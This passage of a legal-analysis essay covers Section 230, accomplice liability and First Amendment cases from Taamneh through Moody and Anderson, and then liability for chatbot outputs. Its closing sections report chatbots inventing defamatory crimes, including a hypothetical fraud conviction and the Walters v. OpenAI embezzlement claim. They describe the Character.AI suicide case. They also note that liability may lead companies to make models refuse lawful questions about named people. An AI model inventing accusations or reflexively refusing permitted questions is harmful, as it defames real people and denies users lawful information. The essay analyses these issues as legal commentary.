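Kneedler applied a version of the over-removal argument to money, warning that banks might withdraw from unstable countries and charities might suffer if the Court defined aiding and abetting too broadly. Nobody applied it to users' posts. Keller attributed this partly to timing, since briefs in *Taamneh* were due around Thanksgiving and few free-speech groups filed in time, while *Gonzalez* attracted 48 briefs on the platforms' side.

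### The rulings

Thomas wrote the unanimous opinion in the companies' favor. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, he said that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." He treated *Halberstam* as a framework to apply in light of the older common law, not as a set of facts to match. The blog criticized the Court for having "cast aside Congress's interpretive guidance," which was similar to Schnapper's argument about Hamilton.

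Thomas wrote that a defendant must have helped someone commit an act of terrorism, a standard neither side wanted. Helping ISIS in general was not enough, but the defendant didn't have to know about the specific attack. As Paul, Weiss (2023) explained, the Court also considered knowledge and assistance "in tandem," so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other.

The *Taamneh* family's case was weak on both. The family had never alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the attack. Howe (2023) reports in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* that Thomas described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent," like their relationship with more than a billion other users. He reasoned that holding the companies liable without a closer link to the attack would make them accomplices to every ISIS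 attack anywhere.

Thomas also thought the family was mostly complaining that the companies had failed to stop ISIS. The Court was "leery" of punishing "mere passive nonfeasance" without strong evidence of assistance and guilty knowledge. Thomas noted that criminals also use cell phones and email, and that this doesn't make the phone company an accomplice.

Recommendations didn't change the result. The platforms ran all their content through the same algorithms, so matching some ISIS videos with some users was still passive assistance. This reasoning applies only if the algorithms treated ISIS content like any other content, so it would not protect a platform that used the deliberately pro-ISIS algorithm Kagan had described in *Gonzalez*. Jackson wrote separately that different allegations and records might lead to different conclusions.

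The Court decided *Gonzalez* in a three-page unsigned opinion. Most or all of the complaint seemed to fail under *Taamneh* or under parts of the Ninth Circuit's decision that the family had not challenged, so the justices saw no reason to interpret Section 230.

*Taamneh* removed most of the danger that Douek had complained about, because a platform that isn't liable for general knowledge of terrorist users has less reason to delete lawful posts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* welcomed the ruling on general knowledge as a resounding win for the platform. But the Court did not adopt the speech argument that Douek had found lacking. Justice Thomas relied on the common law of accomplices, wrote about merchants and phone companies rather than readers and speakers, and did not mention *Holder*. If Congress passed a broader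 statute, the Court would have to address the speech question it had avoided. The Court also did not decide what a platform must do when the police identify specific accounts.

### How good were Douek's forecasts?

In October 2022, Douek expected the Court to play "good cop, bad cop" by narrowing Section 230 for recommendations but finding no liability under the ATA, because the law required clearer knowledge and a stronger causal link. Keller thought such a compromise was plausible. Douek was right about the ATA, and roughly right about the reasons, but wrong about Section 230.

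In the February 21 episode of Moderated Content, Douek revised her forecast and predicted that the Court would avoid Section 230 by ruling for the platforms in *Taamneh*. She was right, except that she expected the Court to dismiss *Gonzalez* as a case it should not have taken, and the Court instead sent it back to the Ninth Circuit. Barrett had given a strong hint that morning by asking whether a win for the platforms in *Taamneh* would dispose of *Gonzalez*. Douek was less confident after the next day's argument. The justices asked Waxman hard questions that day but later ruled unanimously for his client.

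### Guns and music

The Supreme Court returned to accomplice liability in 2025, in Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute shields gunmakers from most such suits but, as the Harvard Law Review explained in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), allows claims that they knowingly aided illegal trafficking. The Court unanimously held that failing to prevent others' illegal sales was not enough. Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) described the decision as building on and expanding *Taamneh*. Kagan, who had pressed Waxman about a platform that does nothing, wrote the opinion. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), she said that a manufacturer is not an accomplice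 to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law."

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) involved much more specific knowledge. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, over 160,000 notices about subscribers who were infringing copyright, and sued it for continuing to serve them. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports that the Court ruled for Cox because the company had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but said the majority had "needlessly" curtailed liability, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a basis for liability, and Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes that she drew on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*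 to explain it.

*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it doesn't establish that a platform can ignore a warning about a terrorist's account. But Douek was right that a ruling on aiding and abetting would affect more than terrorism law. The Court has extended a narrow reading of aiding and abetting to copyright, rather than the broad one she feared would spread. That narrow reading is less reassuring about her abortion example, because state courts interpret their own states' laws and don't have to follow the Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute.

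## Are rankings and AI outputs the company's own speech?

Platforms also have a defense under the First Amendment. In the NetChoice cases, they argued that Texas and Florida could not control their moderation because choosing and ranking posts is their own expression. But when someone sues over a post, they invoke Section 230 on the ground that the post came from somebody else. Critics say these two positions are inconsistent.

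### Choosing a letter and writing it

Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, made the critics' argument on Stanford Law School's panel *Social Media and the First Amendment*, held before the Supreme Court ruled in the NetChoice cases. He read Section 230 as withdrawing protection from a company that contributes to the messages on its service. He argued that a company gives up its immunity if it says that its moderation expresses its own views.

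Douek rejected this in March 2024 on Crooked Media's legal podcast Strict Scrutiny, in the episode *Content Moderation, Machine Guns, and Trump's Trial Calendar*. She said the truth was "directly the opposite." In her account, Section 230 is necessary because moderation is a publisher's speech. Publishers are speaking when they choose what to publish, and the common law made them liable for it. In the internet's early days, a court applied that principle to a platform that moderated its users' posts. Congress worried that platforms would either stop moderating or remove far too much, so it gave them immunity.

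A newspaper editor expresses something by choosing which readers' letters to print, so the First Amendment limits the state's power to make her print others. If one letter is libelous, though, the reader who wrote it is the source of the libel. An editor who published the letters on a website could claim First Amendment protection for her selection and Section 230 immunity for the letter's content without contradicting herself.

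Carr's objection is stronger when the plaintiff is complaining about the platform's choice itself. One example is racially targeted housing ads, for which Google agreed that a platform has no immunity. But Carr's version would also remove immunity for an ordinary libelous post just because the platform had ranked it.

Keller, who had listened for this issue at the *Gonzalez* argument, told Douek on Moderated Content that Justices Kavanaugh and Gorsuch had both alluded to ranking as platform speech, but not in a way that revealed how they would vote in the NetChoice cases. Douek wondered whether the justices felt less pressure to interpret Section 230 because those cases would give them "a second bite at the apple." She called the theory cynical and said she wasn't endorsing it.

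### What *Moody* decided

The Florida law barred platforms from moderating journalistic enterprises, or posts by or about political candidates, and required them to apply their rules consistently. The Texas law prohibited moderation based on viewpoint. The states compared platforms to telephone companies, which carry other people's speech without speaking themselves, and the platforms compared themselves to newspapers.

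Douek doubted that the laws would produce more speech. On Strict Scrutiny she gave the example of a platform that had to treat arguments for and against terrorism equally. Its advertisers would not want to appear beside arguments for terrorism, so the platform might ban the subject altogether. She also worried that "fairly easy cases" would lead the Court to make overly broad statements about the First Amendment.

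In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on July 1, 2024, the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out which services the laws covered or how. Justice Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts for Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of services such as Gmail or Uber.

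In a footnote in *Moody*, Kagan also left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, without applying any content standards of the platform's own. Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that such algorithms might get different treatment. A platform applies its own standards when it demotes vaccine misinformation, but it may not be doing so when it shows a woman more cycling videos because she watched the last three. Most large feeds do some of both. The Gonzalez family's complaint was about suggestions based on viewing history, so *Moody* doesn't establish that those suggestions were YouTube's speech.

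Douek discussed the ruling that day with Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, in Moderated Content's *The Supreme Court's Netchoice Ruling* (2024). They were relieved that the Court had rejected both sides' extreme positions. At the argument, the platforms' lawyer, Paul Clement, had said that Gmail might be entitled to delete Tucker Carlson's or Rachel Maddow's account over their political views.

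Douek thought the majority's way of separating Gmail from a news feed might be "somewhat circular." The state can forbid Google to discriminate by viewpoint in Gmail only if Google isn't expressing a message through it. If Google started deleting the Gmail accounts of people it disagreed with, it could claim that it was now expressing one. Lakier agreed and suggested clearer lines the Court could have drawn, such as one between speech to a broad public and messages to individuals.

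Lakier objected more broadly that the opinion gave companies great freedom and their users little attention. It reminded her of *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that struck down limits on corporate election spending. Douek agreed that there were "many, many rhymes" and was struck that Kagan, who had defended those limits as the government's lawyer, now endorsed the principle that the government may not restrict some speakers to amplify others. Douek had said on Strict Scrutiny that government wasn't the only possible threat to free expression.

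The two later developed their criticism in a *Harvard Law Review* article, *Lochner.com?*. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' working hours and became shorthand for judges using the Constitution to shield business from regulation. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, agreed with much of the article in a 2025 reply on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Free Speech and Private Power*. But he emphasized that *Moody* had rejected the idea that property owners have a categorical right to decide what speech their property carries.

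In *Moody*, the justices seemed to assume that a relatively lenient test applies to laws that require disclosures about moderation. This pleased Douek, who generally favors more transparency from platforms. Lakier cautioned that such a law could still fail if it unduly burdened a platform's editorial choices.

### *Anderson* and the cases that disagree

Eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, used the platforms' victory in that case against them. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died after trying the "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves on camera. TikTok had put videos of the challenge on her For You page, a personalized feed. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit, *Anderson v. TikTok*, under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived it.

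The Third Circuit reasoned that if curating a feed is a platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230. The court called the recommendation "TikTok's own 'expressive activity,' and thus its first-party speech," in a passage quoted by TeachPrivacy. It added that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the videos by searching for them, which is the distinction between push and pull that Keller and Douek had thought unworkable.

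The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* says the effect is to make the two protections "inversely related", so the more a platform's choices count as speech, the less immunity it has. Law professor Eric Goldman objected in a post on his blog, *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, that every service curates everything it carries, so the court's reasoning would leave nothing for the statute to protect. The privacy group EPIC thought the court had reached the right result through doubtful reasoning (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*). It argued that overly broad immunity leaves people without a remedy for foreseeable harm and gives companies less reason to design safer products.

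Douek's comments on Strict Scrutiny came five months before *Anderson*, but they answer it. If Congress passed Section 230 because publishing other people's words is a form of speech, TikTok can't lose the immunity just because it was speaking in this sense. The court also read more into *Moody* than Kagan had written. It noted that TikTok's algorithm used age, other demographics and metadata as well as users' activity in the app. But Kagan's footnote concerned whether a platform applies content standards of its own, and using such data is not the same thing.

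The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, the Carolinas and neighboring states, reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the killer by showing him racist material. The court held that Section 230 barred her state-law claims. It compared ranking posts to an editor choosing articles for the front page, and considered both to be part of publishing.

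Later in 2025, a New York appeals court ruled three to two against the plaintiffs in *Patterson v. Meta*, a case arising from the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. The court held that the platforms' recommendations were protected by Section 230 if they were other people's content, and by the First Amendment if they were the platforms' own speech.

The second half of that argument is hasty. *Moody* was about states telling platforms what to carry, and a company with a right to speak can still be liable for what it says. A newspaper, for example, has full First Amendment protection and can still lose a libel suit. Calling the recommendations speech therefore doesn't prove that the plaintiffs in *Patterson* had a weak case, though they may well have had one.

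### When nobody posted the words

Unlike a feed, which orders posts that people wrote, a chatbot produces the sentences itself, a difference Justice Gorsuch raised during the *Gonzalez* argument. He said that artificial intelligence can write poetry and polemics, and that this goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content. He assumed that Section 230 would not protect such material and returned to asking about recommendations.

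Gorsuch was borrowing from the statute, which defines an interactive computer service to include providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." But a company gets no immunity for information it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. Immunity for a chatbot could therefore vary from one answer to the next.

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a builder called Dana Reyes. A customer has posted a false review saying Reyes took a deposit and never came back. If the chatbot finds the review, quotes it accurately and links to it, the company has a good claim to immunity, because the customer wrote the accusation and the chatbot did much the same as a search engine showing an extract from a page.

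Summaries are a harder case. A summary that says "One customer says Reyes kept a deposit and didn't do the work" adds nothing defamatory to the review, and the word "digest" in Section 230 suggests that Congress expected software to condense content. A summary that says "Reyes steals from customers" turns one complaint into a general charge that nobody made. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem in *Roommates*, where it said that an editor who fixes a user's spelling keeps the protection, but one who deletes "not" from "did not steal the artwork" has helped to create the libel. By that standard, a court would have to compare the summary with its source.

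Now suppose the chatbot says that Reyes went to prison for fraud, a claim that appears in no source. The homeowner asked only an innocent question, and there is no other author to sue, so the company's claim to immunity would be very weak.

If the homeowner types in the fraud accusation and asks for help with the grammar, the accusation is his. If he tricks the chatbot into inventing a conviction, he may share responsibility, but the words "in part" mean that the company isn't immune just because he contributed.

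### Should AI companies have immunity?

The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* argues that language models remix and predict speech, and so generally belong with computer services rather than content providers. The argument fits the accurate quotation much better than the invented conviction, because even if the model learned every word of that sentence from other people, none of them accused Reyes of anything.

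Matt Perault, who studied technology policy at the University of North Carolina, argued in Lawfare that Section 230 wouldn't cover AI-generated content. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, told Reason that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing," which makes the developers at least partial creators. But Miers opposes a blanket rule denying AI systems protection. Hiroki reports that she warned such a rule could affect the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's content.

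Her two positions are consistent if courts look at outputs rather than the technology. Search engines and feeds also use machine learning, so a law that denied immunity to anything produced with AI could accidentally cover them. Peter Henderson wrote an article on the subject with Volokh and Mark Lemley. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?*, he similarly expects that some defendants could keep their immunity and that courts will have to examine low-level technical details.

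Under that approach, a judge must first find out where a sentence came from, so they can't grant the quick dismissal that Keller valued in Section 230.

### The chatbot cases

The two best-known rulings on chatbots did not depend on Section 230. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother sued the developers, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed. According to the Free Speech Center, she said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage."

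Conway did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The company could make this argument without claiming to be the speaker, so it could still deny, for the purposes of Section 230, that it wrote the output. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she also treated Character.AI as a product and let claims about defective design and a failure to warn go ahead. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

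In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and got the false answer that it accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the statement, ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. Because OpenAI won on liability, as Twitter had in *Taamneh*, the court did not need to consider immunity. A plaintiff whose employer believed a similar false statement and fired him would have a stronger case.

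Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that chatbot output can be constitutionally protected speech and still give rise to claims such as defamation. The *Patterson* majority did not address this distinction.

The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. By July 2026 courts seemed increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the first stage of a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). That reluctance lets plaintiffs start gathering evidence, but it doesn't mean they will win or that a company could never claim immunity for an accurate quotation.

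### What Douek's reasoning implies for AI

Douek does not appear to have said publicly whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. Her podcast, *Moderated Content*, has often dealt with AI. The 2024 episodes she lists include discussions of deepfakes, computer-generated child abuse imagery and OpenAI's report on covert influence campaigns, but none of their descriptions mentions immunity for AI outputs. What follows is therefore inference from her comments on platforms.

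Douek says Congress wanted platforms to be able to moderate their users without becoming liable for what the users said. Her account weighs against immunity for the invented conviction, because a chatbot that makes up a crime isn't moderating anyone. Her doubts about judges drawing technical lines would apply mainly to summaries, especially when a search engine puts one above its ordinary results and the same page contains quotations, rankings and new sentences.

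Her concern about over-removal applies less easily to chatbots. When a platform deletes a post because it fears liability, the user loses a chance to speak. A chatbot company would more likely make its model refuse to discuss named people or sensitive subjects, which silences no particular author. But the person asking would still lose lawful information, perhaps about a politician's actual criminal conviction. Douek complained that nobody in the *Taamneh* courtroom had considered how liability affects speech.
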